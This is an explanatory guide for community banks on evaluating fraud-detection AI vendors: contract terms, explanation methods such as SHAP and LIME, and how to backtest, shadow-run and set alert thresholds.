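In *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026), Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade body, suggests asking vendors how they trained a model, what data they used, where it came from and how old the data is. She was speaking of language models, but the questions suit fraud scores equally well. The answers and figures in this table are invented.

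| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payments trained the model, and from when? | 140 banks, 60 of them under $1 billion in assets, from January 2024 to March 2026. Few had many farm customers. | Billions of transactions from across the industry. |
| What do you count as fraud caught? | A fraudulent payment that we flagged before the money left. We report the number and the dollars. | We stop 95% of fraud. |
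| How many false positives do banks of our size get? | Nine clients of your size get 12 to 30 alerts per 10,000 payments, and 3% to 6% of the alerts are fraud. | Clients see up to 60% fewer false positives. |
| How do you learn about fraud that the model missed? | From clients' monthly files of customer claims. The figures take about three months to settle. | The model learns continuously. |
| Which frauds does it catch badly? | Scams in which the customer sends the money from her own phone. | We have no known gaps. |
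| Who sets the threshold? | You do. The software first estimates how many alerts a change would add. | Our experts optimise it for you. |
| How will we hear about model updates? | In writing, 30 days ahead, with results on your own payments. For urgent fixes, the same day. | Updates are seamless. |
| What does a reviewer see besides the score? | Up to five reason codes and the account data behind them. Here is the full list of codes. | Our AI is fully transparent. |
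| What happens when a reviewer overrides the system? | The payment goes out, and the log keeps the reviewer's name and reason. We wait 60 days before training on the verdict. | Clients rarely need to override it. |
| What do the logs contain, and can we export them? | Every score, action, user and model version for five years, as a plain file, at no charge. | Everything is in the dashboard. |
| What happens if alerts rise tenfold in a day? | An analyst calls you within 30 minutes and proposes temporary rules. You approve them. We don't charge for the extra volume. | Our platform scales automatically. |
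| What happens to payments if your service fails? | You decide in advance, for each payment type, whether they wait or pass under fixed rules. | We have excellent uptime. |

Vendors' evasive answers are often true. For example, a cloud service can score ten times as many payments, but the invented bank would then receive about 130 alerts a day instead of 13. At 15 minutes each, a day's alerts would take about 33 hours to review. Rivner advises every bank to work out the volume at which manual review becomes unworkable. His company sells a remedy for this problem, but the arithmetic is correct regardless.

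The bank then checks the answers with other banks of similar size. Vendors choose their happiest clients as references, so it helps to find others. One place to look is the ICBA's online network for community bankers, where members already discuss vendor management, according to Independent Banker's *Vendor Management is a Balancing Act*. A fraud officer at another bank can say how many alerts arrived last month and whether the vendor gave notice before the last update. A former client is even more useful, especially for learning how much it cost to leave.

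### What to put in the contract

A bank can't rely much on a sales promise unless the contract repeats it. The most important term for oversight should give the bank access to the model's scores and reasons for every payment, including those below the threshold. Without those scores, the invented bank can't tell whether its five missed frauds fell just below the threshold or scored as low as ordinary payments.

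Fredrikson, a law firm, advises banks to check whether a software contract mentions updates. For a fraud model, the contract should require notice of each change, a description of it and a comparison of alerts before and after. A right to refuse updates is hard to obtain, because a vendor that runs one model for hundreds of banks can't easily maintain an old version for one of them. A bank is more likely to get the right to adjust the alert threshold after an update.

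The contract should state how the vendor may use customers' data. The bank can allow training for fraud detection, prohibit sale and unrelated uses, and set a date for deletion. Small banks benefit from pooled data, and they would lose that benefit if every client prohibited training.

Most small banks lack the staff to inspect a vendor's offices, so for them audit rights mainly mean the right to receive new audit and validation reports, ask questions about them and pass them to an examiner. In another example from the joint guide, a bank finds a computing provider's standard audit clause too weak. The bank requests monthly reports on recovery tests and the right to visit, and looks into other providers in the meantime.

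Service levels are the measurable standards that the vendor must meet. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If payments were evenly spread, the invented bank would send around 200 of them unscored in that time. The contract should therefore also cover the time to return a score, the hours of support and the time to fix a fault. Fredrikson notes that many contracts omit support terms, but that vendors will often add a schedule if the bank asks. Hurtig suggests keeping a one-page summary of service levels and remedies, so that nobody has to search the whole contract during a failure.

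A guaranteed detection rate is harder to get, and vendors can fairly refuse one because criminals change their methods. A bank could instead ask for the right to end the contract if the rate stays below an agreed level for two quarters. The longer period matters because, with only 20 frauds a month, a low rate in a single month may be due to chance.

The contract should require the vendor to report faults in its service as well as data breaches. For example, if the online-banking company stops sending the field that identifies a new phone, the model will keep producing scores, but they will be less accurate. The vendor should have to report such a fault within hours. The contract should also limit the vendor's right to suspend the service when the bank exceeds a usage cap, because volume rises during a fraud attack.

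### When the vendor will not negotiate

Many bankers will object that a small bank can't obtain such terms. Hurtig (2025) writes that core contracts run to nearly 100 pages, favour the processor and are presented to boards as standard and non-negotiable. In Banking Exchange's *Core system contract tips*, Aaron Silva, who negotiates with core processors for banks, says that only 2% of banks voluntarily leave their processor in a year, so a threat to leave is "98% bluff". Both men advise banks for a living and have an interest in saying that skilled bargaining helps, but their account of the problem is believable because it matches the complaints that community banks made to the OCC.

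The objection applies most to core processors and less to specialists, which are easier to replace. Starting early helps even with a core processor. Silva recommends opening talks 24 to 30 months before a five-year contract ends, while the bank still has time to switch. A bank can also focus on requests the vendor can easily grant, such as notice of updates and a free export of the logs.

Banks can request contract changes together, since a vendor that ignores one client's request for better logs may listen to its whole user group. In 2016, the Golden Contract Coalition set out to pool community banks' bargaining power and claimed 165 interested institutions (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). That figure doesn't measure whether their contracts improved, and banks that bargain jointly need legal advice on competition law. Using model clauses from a trade body is an easier way to cooperate. It saves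 legal fees, and a vendor can't easily dismiss a clause as unusual if many of its clients use it.

Pooled reviews could reduce the work of gathering evidence. In November 2026, the ICBA and two associations of financial technology companies founded the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council (T-PASC). Many banks could use the same assessment of a vendor, and the vendor would be reassessed after a material change in its business or operations, according to National Law Review's *T-PASC Launches to Develop Common Standards for Bank Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC and the state supervisors will take part as observers, but the assessments are voluntary and each bank stays responsible for its own vendors, according to National Law Review's *FDIC and State Banking Regulators Announce Support for T-PASC Initiative* (2026). The council still has to write its standards. For fraud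 detection, an important question is whether retraining a model will count as a material change and so require a new assessment. Two of the three founders also represent the kind of companies the council will assess, which is a reason to check how strict the standards are.

In September 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC stated that they will consider core processors' transparency, contract terms and technology when deciding how closely to supervise them. The Paypers' *The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC clarify bank core provider oversight* lists unclear exit fees, limits on connecting outside vendors and reluctance to share information among the factors. A bank can cite the statement as another argument in negotiations and tell its examiner if the processor refuses. But the statement gives the bank no contractual right, and the NCUA did not join it.

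If the vendor still refuses, the bank can use the product more narrowly. For example, if the invented bank can't get notice of updates, it could let the system hold payments but not freeze accounts, and count alerts every week. It normally sees about 92, so a sudden rise to 150 would suggest that the vendor's system or the fraud itself has changed. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the proposed replacement for the 2023 guidance on third parties accepts that a bank may leave some risk in place because it lacks bargaining power. But narrower use isn't enough if a vendor won't provide scores or logs in any form. The bank then has almost no way to check the product and should buy another.

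### Planning the exit

The bank should plan its exit before it signs, because the terms are much harder to improve once it wants to leave. Millington Bank in New Jersey would have owed its core processor, FIS, $4 million, nearly a year's profit, if it had sold itself, according to court documents described in PYMNTS's *Community Banks Voice Frustration With Core Tech Providers*. This is one disputed case about a whole core system, and a contract for only a fraud product should cost far less to exit. According to the Kansas City Fed, FIS also began offering some community banks and credit unions a contract in 2020 with no required length and clearly defined exit fees.

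The contract should set what the bank pays to leave, the format in which the vendor returns data, and the date by which the vendor deletes its copies. It should also require the vendor to keep the old system running alongside the new one for a few months. The bank needs the vendor to return its alerts, scores, reason codes, logs and reviewers' decisions, some of which it may have to keep for anti-money-laundering examinations. The bank will not get the model or what it has learned about customers, so the next vendor will need labelled history to start from.

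The hypothetical bank produces 4,800 verdicts a year. It can protect them by exporting a copy every quarter and checking that someone can open the file. If the first export arrives as a separate PDF page for each verdict, the bank still has most of the contract term to get the format fixed.

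## What a vendor can explain about a flag

When the system holds a payment, a vendor's explanation can help the bank understand how the model behaves in general and why it flagged this payment. To judge whether the flag is right, the bank needs facts from outside the model, such as what the customer says on the phone.

The vendor could correctly explain that the $1,900 payment to the roofer was flagged because the payee was new and the amount unusually high, but the payment was still legitimate. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) likewise point out in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* that knowing why a model made a prediction may not be enough to judge whether the prediction is correct.

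The Financial Stability Board uses "global explainability" for a model's general behaviour and "local explainability" for a single output. A global explanation can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in one alert. For example, OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses a model to find money mule accounts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the customer's age had the largest average influence on the model's scores, and that the model flagged older customers disproportionately. A manager should know this before a customer complains. The OCBC team says that inputs like age need regular review because they can lead to discrimination.

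### From fixed rules to SHAP values

When a fixed rule flags a transaction, the rule is the explanation. If Jonesburg State Bank stops a $600 Zelle transfer, the reason is the $500 cap, and anyone can check it in seconds. But rules usually test one feature at a time, as Zhang and colleagues point out, while a mule account tends to stand out through a combination of slightly unusual features. A model can learn such combinations, but the bank then needs a separate calculation to explain the result.

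The most common explanation method is SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". It starts from a baseline, the model's average output for a set of comparison payments. It then divides the difference between the flagged payment's score and the baseline among the inputs. Each input's share is its SHAP value.

Suppose the roofer's customer had also bought a new phone that week. All the figures here are invented.

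| Input | SHAP value (log-odds) | Running total | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −6.0 | 0.25% |
| New payee | +1.8 | −4.2 | 1.5% |
| Unusual amount | +1.5 | −2.7 | 6% |
| New device | +1.4 | −1.3 | 21% |
| Long-held account | −0.4 | −1.7 | 15% |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud. The probability for a total *x* is 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). SHAP values for this kind of model add up in log-odds but not in percentages. The order of the rows is the only reason the new device seems to add 15 percentage points in the table and the new payee only about one.

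The invented bank should not read the 15% as the chance of fraud either, because fraud is more common among the vendor's comparison payments than among the bank's own.

The +1.8 for the new payee is an average over the different orders in which the inputs can be added. Suppose that, in an otherwise typical payment, a new payee alone raises the log-odds by 1.2, a new device alone raises them by 0.8, and both together raise them by 3.2 because the combination is especially suspicious. If the payee is added first, it gets 1.2 and the device gets the remaining 2.0. If the device is added first, it gets 0.8 and the payee gets 2.4. The averages are 1.8 for the payee and 1.4 for the device. In this example, the amount and the age of the account have the same effect in any order.

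With *n* inputs, the general formula for the SHAP value of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have this payment's values and the rest have values from the comparison payments.

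OCBC's model has 280 inputs, which form far too many sets to test one by one. Many fraud models consist of decision trees, and a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to calculate exact values quickly. For other kinds of model, the software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets.

### What reason codes leave out

Most reviewers will never see that table. To produce reason codes from it, a vendor's software might discard the negative values, keep the two largest of the rest and replace each with a fixed label. The reviewer then sees "new payee" and "unusual amount".

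The label omits the new phone, although its value was only 0.1 below the amount's. The phone may be the most useful of the three facts, because it suggests that someone else has taken over the account, while a new payee and a large amount also fit an ordinary bill. The reviewer also doesn't learn that the long-held account counted in the customer's favour, that the payee and the phone were more suspicious together than apart, or how unusual the amount was. The reviewer will judge the alert differently for a customer who normally sends $1,500 than for one who normally sends $50.

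A longer list of inputs leaves out less of the score. OCBC's software passes on the ten largest of the 280 SHAP values, with the account data behind each. But the fifteen most influential inputs together carried only about 46% of the total weight across 400 customers, so much of a typical score comes from inputs that a short list omits. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that, on public fraud data, one neural network's SHAP explanations scored near chance on a test of whether the top five inputs were enough to account for a prediction.

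### LIME, counterfactuals and similar cases

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") makes thousands of altered copies of the payment, perhaps with a different amount or hour, and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting the copies most similar to the original payment most heavily, and presents the weights as reasons for the flag. These weights describe the simple formula, which may not match the model well.

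*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME with other explanation methods on real card-fraud alerts at Feedzai, a fraud-detection vendor. The model had 111 inputs, but LIME's explanations used only 34 of them, and one input appeared in almost 90% of the explanations. A reviewer who sees the same reason on nine out of ten alerts will soon stop reading it.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the outcome, such as "the payment would have passed if it had come from her old phone". To find one, the software changes an input and runs the model again. Suppose the invented system holds any payment the model scores above 10%. With the old phone, the total falls to −3.7, or about 2.4%, and the payment passes. Subtracting the phone's SHAP value from the original total would wrongly give −3.1, or 4.3%, because the phone counts for more when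 the payee is also new. The payment would also have passed with a known payee or with a usual amount. All three counterfactuals are true, and the vendor's choice of which to display affects what the reviewer checks first.

Software can also show the reviewer similar past cases and how they turned out, which comes closest to addressing whether the flag is right. Weerts and colleagues built a prototype for the Dutch bank Rabobank that finds past transactions resembling the current alert and plots them as dots. Closer dots represent more similar cases, and each dot's colour shows whether the case was fraud. If most of the nearby dots are false positives, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the alert.

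The prototype can compare the SHAP values of two transactions instead of their raw data. Payments of $9,900 and $10,100 that are otherwise identical may look alike to a person, but a model with a cut-off at $10,000 would treat them differently. In simulations on the bank's fraud data, comparing SHAP values was the best way to find relevant cases. It took about 20 of these cases to judge alerts better than by using the model's own score.

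Four fraud analysts at a large bank tried the prototype and rated it 5.64 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.96 for ease of use. The trial was small and did not measure whether their decisions improved. A small bank would also have fewer past cases to draw on. The invented bank confirms 180 frauds a year from its alerts, so an unusual scam might have no close match.

A few similar cases can also mislead. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave an AI agent 60 difficult cases from a synthetic set of payments, along with the model's score, SHAP values, and the two nearest fraudulent and two nearest honest past cases. The agent was right in 65.0% of the cases, while following the score would have been right in 71.7%. It disagreed with the score eight times, always because an honest past case looked closer, and was wrong in six of them. The agent often wrote a coherent rationale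 for its mistakes.

### Explanations written by a language model

Vendors increasingly use a language model to turn SHAP values into sentences. OCBC did this after its analysts found charts of SHAP values slow to read and hard to understand without knowing the definition of each input. The analysts preferred a phrase such as "a sudden spike in inflows" to a variable name with a number beside it.

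A language model's explanation can be wrong even when the SHAP values are right. Zhang and colleagues tested three language models on 20 confirmed mule accounts. The models sometimes exaggerated a SHAP value tenfold, and they misread the ratio of money coming in to money going out. The model OCBC chose scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) audits one case in which a language model explained a credit score. The model said that three of the four factors raised the risk, when the SHAP and LIME values showed that they lowered it. It made this error even though its instructions restricted it to the factors provided. The model was very small, and larger ones probably make this mistake less often.

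*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes the general risk that an explanation may be plausible but not faithful to the model. The bank can ask the vendor to display the reason codes beside the text, so that a reviewer can check whether each sentence matches a code and correctly treats that factor as raising or lowering suspicion. In the roofer's case, a reviewer could easily catch a sentence that called the long-held account suspicious.

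### When the reasons depend on the method

Correlated inputs can distort SHAP values. Suppose the vendor adds an input for "first payment to this account number", which nearly always has the same value as "new payee". SHAP may then split the 1.8 into 0.9 for each, and the new payee drops from first place to third, behind the amount and the device. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated inputs a positive value and the other a negative one. A vendor can reduce the problem by adding up the SHAP values of related inputs before ranking them.

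The reasons given for a flag also depend on which payments the vendor uses for comparison. Suppose a farmer pays $40,000 for seed. If the vendor compares this with payments from all its client banks, the amount looks like the main reason for the score. If it uses spring payments from other farm accounts instead, the score is the same, but the amount hardly matters, and the baseline and the other inputs account for most of the score. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice of comparison data as a basic design decision in any SHAP calculation, so the vendor should be able to say which payments it uses.

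If the software estimates SHAP values by sampling, the reasons it gives for flagging a payment can change when someone runs it again on the same payment. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by repeating such calculations on public data with the model and the case fixed. With one neural network and a large set of credit records, the top reason differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, it stayed the same about 96% of the time. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee stable reasons. These results don't apply to exact TreeSHAP, so an institution may want to ask its vendor which method the software uses.

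Sampling can be slow, too. One of their calculations took about 24 hours for 9,000 cases, or nearly ten seconds per case. That is too slow for an instant payment, but at that rate the software could explain all 400 of the invented bank's monthly alerts in just over an hour.

Different methods often give different reasons for the same flag. In the Feedzai study, each explanation listed six inputs. On average, SHAP and LIME shared 41% of them, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another method for decision trees, shared 53%. The Financial Stability Board advises institutions not to rely on a single method and, where appropriate, to combine two or more. Averaging the results could hide the disagreement, though. *XALIGN* (2026) recommends presenting a reason as uncertain where the methods disagree. A small bank can't run these comparisons itself, but it can ask the vendor to explain a few alerts with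 a second method and mark the reasons that change.

### What the vendor will not disclose

Some flags are based on reports from other banks. Suppose the roofer's account had received payments that three other banks reported as fraud. The vendor may be unable to name the banks or describe the cases, so the reviewer sees only "payee risk". She can't check this reason in her own files, but it would still help her to know whether the fraud was confirmed or only suspected, and how old the warning is.

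Detailed explanations can also leak information about the data used to train a shared model. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) trained an attack program to tell from SHAP values whether a particular transaction was in a model's training data. It was right 61.67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had deliberately built a model that memorised its data and given the attack program direct access to the SHAP values, so the risk in practice may be lower. The finding is a fair reason for a vendor to restrict bulk exports of exact SHAP values, but it only weakly supports hiding the main reasons for an alert from the bank's own reviewer.

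Vendors also cite trade secrecy, and they have a legitimate interest in keeping their code and the exact design of their inputs from competitors. They can protect both and still give the bank the full list of reason codes, what each one means, and the account data behind a particular flag.

The fear of informing fraudsters is most justified for counterfactuals. A thief who learns that a payment would have passed at $1,200 will send $1,200 next time. But this is mainly a reason to withhold such details from outsiders. Reviewers need them, and the bank can record who looks at them in case an employee misuses them.

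### What each audience needs

A reviewer needs to see, in plain words, the specific facts behind the flag and any facts in the customer's favor. She can check "New phone, first used Tuesday at 6:40 p.m." but not "device risk: high." Customer-service staff need a shorter version. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) counts both fraud analysts and customer-service staff as users of the same system but warns that one measure of usefulness doesn't capture the needs of both.

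The manager responsible for the system needs the global explanation: which inputs matter most across all payments, which customers the system flags most often, and what changed after the last update. If "new device" was the top reason for 10% of alerts in May and 60% in June, the online-banking company may have changed how it identifies phones.

An examiner is more likely to ask whether the bank can reconstruct a decision months later. To do that, the bank needs a log that nobody can alter undetected, containing the score, the reasons shown to the reviewer, the model version and the reviewer's decision. The bank should store the original reasons because recalculating them may produce different ones. For money-laundering alerts, *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) notes that institutions typically need a rationale they can include in a suspicious activity report.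 A score alone would not be enough, since the report has to describe what the customer did.

The customer needs to know what happened to her money and how to get the payment released. SHAP values would rarely help her. What else the bank owes her is a separate legal question.

### Accuracy against explainability

The Financial Stability Board accepts that better predictions may justify using a less explainable model for some fraud detection, but suggests that credit decisions may need more explainability. Where explainability is limited, it expects institutions to compensate with other controls, such as tighter limits on what the system may do, more testing, comparison with a second model, or closer human review. If these don't reduce the risk enough, the institution should consider a more explainable system, even if it is less accurate.

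Under OCBC's old rules, analysts confirmed about 130 mule accounts a month, or 61% of 211 alerts. With a complex new model, they confirmed about 270, or 89% of 302 alerts. The bank's own staff reported these figures, which come from one month at one large bank. Zhang and colleagues compared the model with fixed rules but did not test a simpler model that people can read directly, so the gain may not require a complex one.

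Such models are called interpretable. Examples include short decision trees and points systems, in which each input adds or subtracts points and the total is the score. According to Pratama and Tseng, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models like these because explanations added afterwards can be unstable or misleading. With a points system, the list of points is the actual calculation, so no one has to estimate how much each input mattered or choose between methods that give different estimates.

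The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Jesus and colleagues write that simpler models generally predict much less accurately, though most of these researchers worked for a company that sells complex ones. Pratama and Tseng describe the advantage of complex models over a simple statistical formula in credit scoring as material but not overwhelming. Their own five-model system missed only six fewer defaults out of 1,422 than a more ordinary one. The ordinary one was also hard to interpret, so this only shows that extra complexity can bring little improvement. Interpretable models have another weakness in fraud detection. If one of the inputs is the vendor's secret "payee risk" number, a readable formula doesn't explain how that number was calculated.

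The invented bank can ask its vendor how many more frauds the complex model catches than an interpretable one with the same number of alerts. Suppose the complex model catches 15 a month and the interpretable one catches 14. The bank's missed frauds cost $2,000 on average, so catching one more each month is worth about $24,000 a year. That seems a good reason to accept the complex model for holding payments, since a reviewer checks each hold and can release an honest payment the same day. It is a weaker reason to let the model freeze accounts by itself, because a customer who can't pay her rent will want a fuller explanation than "device risk". If the vendor has never made the comparison, it has little basis for claiming that the complexity is necessary.

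### Ten cases for the demonstration

A bank can test a vendor's explanations before it buys by bringing ten of its own past cases to the demonstration. The invented bank might choose these:

| Cases | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Three account takeovers that the current system caught | Does the explanation mention the new phone or the password reset? |
| Two frauds that the current system missed | If the score is low, can the vendor explain why? |
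| Three false positives, including the roofer | Are the stated facts true, and do the facts in the customer's favour appear? |
| One large farm payment at harvest | Which customers does the vendor compare the farmer with? |
| One payment to an account that turned out to be a mule account | How much can the vendor say about a payee at another bank? |

The bank removes names and outcomes from the case files and has the vendor sign a confidentiality agreement. The files should include several months of history for each account, because many models compare a payment with the customer's past behaviour. Before the demonstration, someone who knows the cases writes down the two or three facts that mattered most in each.

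The vendor then runs the cases, and the bank's reviewers compare each explanation with the file. They check whether every stated fact is true, whether the explanation includes the facts that mattered, and whether they would know what to check next. They also ask the vendor to rerun two of the cases unchanged, to see whether the reasons stay the same. Finally, they ask it to rerun one case with the customer's old phone in place of the new one. If "new device" was listed as a main reason, the score should fall noticeably.

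The most serious failure in an explanation is a false fact. If the system reports a new device for a customer who has used the same phone for two years, either the data are wrong or the software has described them incorrectly, and the bank should find out which before going further. If the explanation is true but omits the main fact, the vendor may only need to display more reason codes. An explanation that matches the model but not the reviewer's view is not necessarily a failure, because the model may have used a pattern the reviewer overlooked.

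Ten cases are far too few to measure how much fraud the system catches, and a vendor could explain all ten well even if its system misses half the fraud. The bank should keep the cases and run them again after major updates. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining a model on the same data can change the top reasons listed for a flag, so reviewers may start to see unfamiliar explanations even if the number of alerts hardly changes.

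## Testing the system and setting the alert threshold

To measure how much fraud a system catches, the bank needs a backtest, in which the system scores past payments whose outcome the bank already knows. A shadow run comes next, in which the system scores live payments without acting on them. Neither requires a data scientist. The bank needs someone who can export payments from the core processor, someone who knows the fraud cases, and a spreadsheet. (Three months of the invented bank's payments make 600,000 rows, which fit on one Excel sheet.)

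### Running a backtest

Suppose the invented bank starts comparing its current system with a rival vendor's in December 2026. It tests both on payments from June, July and August. Customers have had at least three months to report fraud on these payments, and the rival vendor trained its model on data up to March, so the model can't have learned from them. The bank also uses payments from October 2025 to see how many harvest payments the rival system would flag, but not to measure detection, because that month falls inside the training period.

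The bank writes down what would count as a pass before anyone sees the results. The Financial Stability Board prefers this to setting the standard afterwards. The hypothetical bank might require the rival system to catch more fraud than the current one with the same 400 alerts a month.

One employee, preferably not the person who wants to buy the product, then labels every payment and records how and when the bank learned the outcome.

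| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed fraud | The customer reported the payment, or staff established that it was fraudulent |
| Confirmed honest | Staff reached the customer and checked the payment with her |
| Presumed honest | Nobody has complained after three months |
| Unknown | The bank stopped the payment and never found out |

The bank withholds these labels from the vendor and sends only the payments and several months of earlier history for each account. It must also remove any field that reveals whether a payment was fraudulent, such as a refund, a replacement card, a case number or a later account closure.

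Such clues can be hard to spot. Sharma found one in a widely used set of synthetic payments. For 99.45% of the frauds, the change in the sender's balance matched the amount sent almost exactly, compared with 21.3% of the honest payments. This quirk of the simulator raised the model's average precision to 0.998, where 1 means that every fraud ranks above every honest payment. Deleting the calculated difference between the balance change and the amount did not help, because the model could recalculate it from the balances. If a vendor's backtest looks nearly perfect, the bank should check for a leak.

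The vendor scores the payments in time order with one fixed version of the model, using only information that was available at the time of each payment. If another bank reported a payee in August, that report must not raise the score of a payment from June. The bank compares the scores with its labels only after the vendor has returned a score for every payment. The bank then sets the rival system's threshold so that it raises 1,200 alerts over the three months, as many as the current system raised.

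The bank tests its current system using the scores it recorded when the payments were made. Bank staff have been sending their verdicts to that system's vendor for months, so today's version may have been trained on the payments in the test.

### The shadow run

The rival's system then receives live payments for two months while the current one still makes the decisions. A live feed is often less complete and tidy than a backtest file, so the bank uses this shadow run to check whether scores arrive within a second, whether the data on phones and password changes come through, and how many alerts to expect on a payday or a Saturday night. For each payment, the bank logs the score, the time it took, the model version, what each system would have done, and later the outcome.

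Two months contain only about 40 frauds, so the bank learns less from the shadow run about detection than about technical integration. The bank also has to decide what to do when the rival's system gives a high score to a payment that the current system has passed. Ignoring a probable theft to keep the test clean would be hard to defend to the customer. A reviewer could check the three highest-scoring payments of this kind each day, which takes about half an hour, and record them separately so that the current system isn't credited with any fraud found. Otherwise, reviewers shouldn't see the rival's scores, because the scores could influence their verdicts and therefore the labels.

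### Payments whose outcome nobody knows

Some labels simply arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real system, banks blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and a large majority within a week to ten days. Scams can take longer to surface because victims must first realise they have been tricked. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of Brazil's instant-payment system, draws on complaint statistics and assumes that about a third of victims report quickly, typically within 20 minutes, while the rest typically take five days. Brazil gives customers 80 days to contest a payment, so waiting three months for labels seems reasonable. A scam victim may even assure the reviewer by phone that a payment is fine, then report it as fraud weeks later. The bank then has to change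 the label from "confirmed honest" to "confirmed fraud".

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period". Waiting longer solves that problem, but it doesn't help with payments the bank stopped, because a purchase can turn out to be fraudulent only if nobody declined it (*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, 2022). According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a delay unrelated to the model or the outcome only makes the measured result out of date, but the result is biased if labels are missing because of what the model decided.

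Suppose fixed rules stopped 12 other payments during the three months and the customers never called back. The rival's system flags 45 of the 60 known frauds, a detection rate of 75%, and four of these 12 payments. The rate would be 77% (49 of 64) if only those four were fraud, and 66% (45 of 68) if only the other eight were. The bank should report that range and, in future, phone the customer after every such stop.

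The labels are also biased towards the current system. Staff investigated every payment it flagged, but fraud among the other payments is found only if the customer notices it, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their statements. If the rival flags a fraud that nobody reported, the backtest counts it as a false positive. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes this problem on an online platform, where many flagged accounts were missing from the list of known fraudsters but were later banned in other fraud cases. The invented bank can review the 50 highest-scoring payments that only the rival flagged, which takes about ten hours.

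A more thorough remedy is to investigate a random sample of the payments that the system let through. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulates such audits on public data and finds that they supply the missing evidence but use up reviewers' time. For online purchases, the total share of payments that people had to review was lowest, at 23%, when 10% of payments were audited. Auditing 5% provided too little evidence to trust the model with many decisions, while auditing 30% added too much work.

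But nearly 4% of those purchases were fraudulent. At the invented bank, only five of the 199,600 unflagged payments each month are fraudulent, so a random audit of 100 a month would find one fraud about every 33 years. The bank would do better to check the 50 payments each month that scored just below the threshold. If 1% of those are fraudulent, it will find one about every two months.

### How much 60 frauds can show

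The current system flagged 45 of the 60 frauds in the three months, or 75%. A different three months would have brought different frauds and probably a different percentage. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the figure. With *n* frauds, a measured rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, a common formula (Wilson's) puts its ends at

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

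Here the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The 600,000 payments in the file don't narrow it, because only the frauds count towards a detection rate. To get within five percentage points either way, the bank would need about 290 frauds, which is more than 14 months' worth.

The interval is still narrow enough to test some advertised rates. A system that caught 95% of this bank's fraud would have flagged about 57 of the 60 cases, and chance doesn't explain a result as low as 45. Either the system works less well on these customers or the vendor counts its successes differently. The result is consistent with an advertised rate of 80%, which would mean 48 cases flagged, because a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

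Some advertised rates don't show how many frauds the software lets through. The company that Rivner heads claims that its product resolves more than 88% of alerts automatically. At 88%, it would close 352 of the invented bank's 400 monthly alerts. Closing 352 alerts at random would achieve the same rate but let through about 13 of the 15 frauds. The bank therefore has to ask how many of the automatically closed alerts turned out to be fraud.

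Suppose the rival system catches 49 of the same 60 frauds, or 82%, compared with 75% for the first system. Because the bank tested both systems on the same cases, it can compare them using only the cases where their results differ.

| | Rival caught it | Rival missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Current system caught it | 41 | 4 |
| Current system missed it | 8 | 7 |

The systems disagree on 12 frauds, of which the rival catches eight and the other system catches four. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would come up 39% of the time. A split of ten to two would be much better evidence that the rival is the better system, because a split at least that uneven would come up by chance only 4% of the time.

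The bank should also read the 12 cases one by one. An account takeover costs it about $7,000 and a typical card fraud $750, so a new system that catches eight card frauds the current one misses, but misses four takeovers the current one catches, is the worse choice. Takeovers are rarer still, which makes it hard to test the earlier requirement that a new system catch half of those the current one misses. There were only 12 last year, and if the new system catches six, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 25% to 75%.

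A small bank will therefore often finish a careful test without clear evidence that one system is better. It then has reason to choose based on price, data access and contract terms, or to keep its current system. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business partly because the new model did not consistently outperform the simpler one already in use.

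### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more fraud and creates more work. The bank can see how much fraud each possible threshold would catch by sorting the backtest's scores and counting the frauds above it. Earlier sections assumed that each alert takes 15 minutes to review, but suppose the bank has timed its reviewers and found that they take 12.

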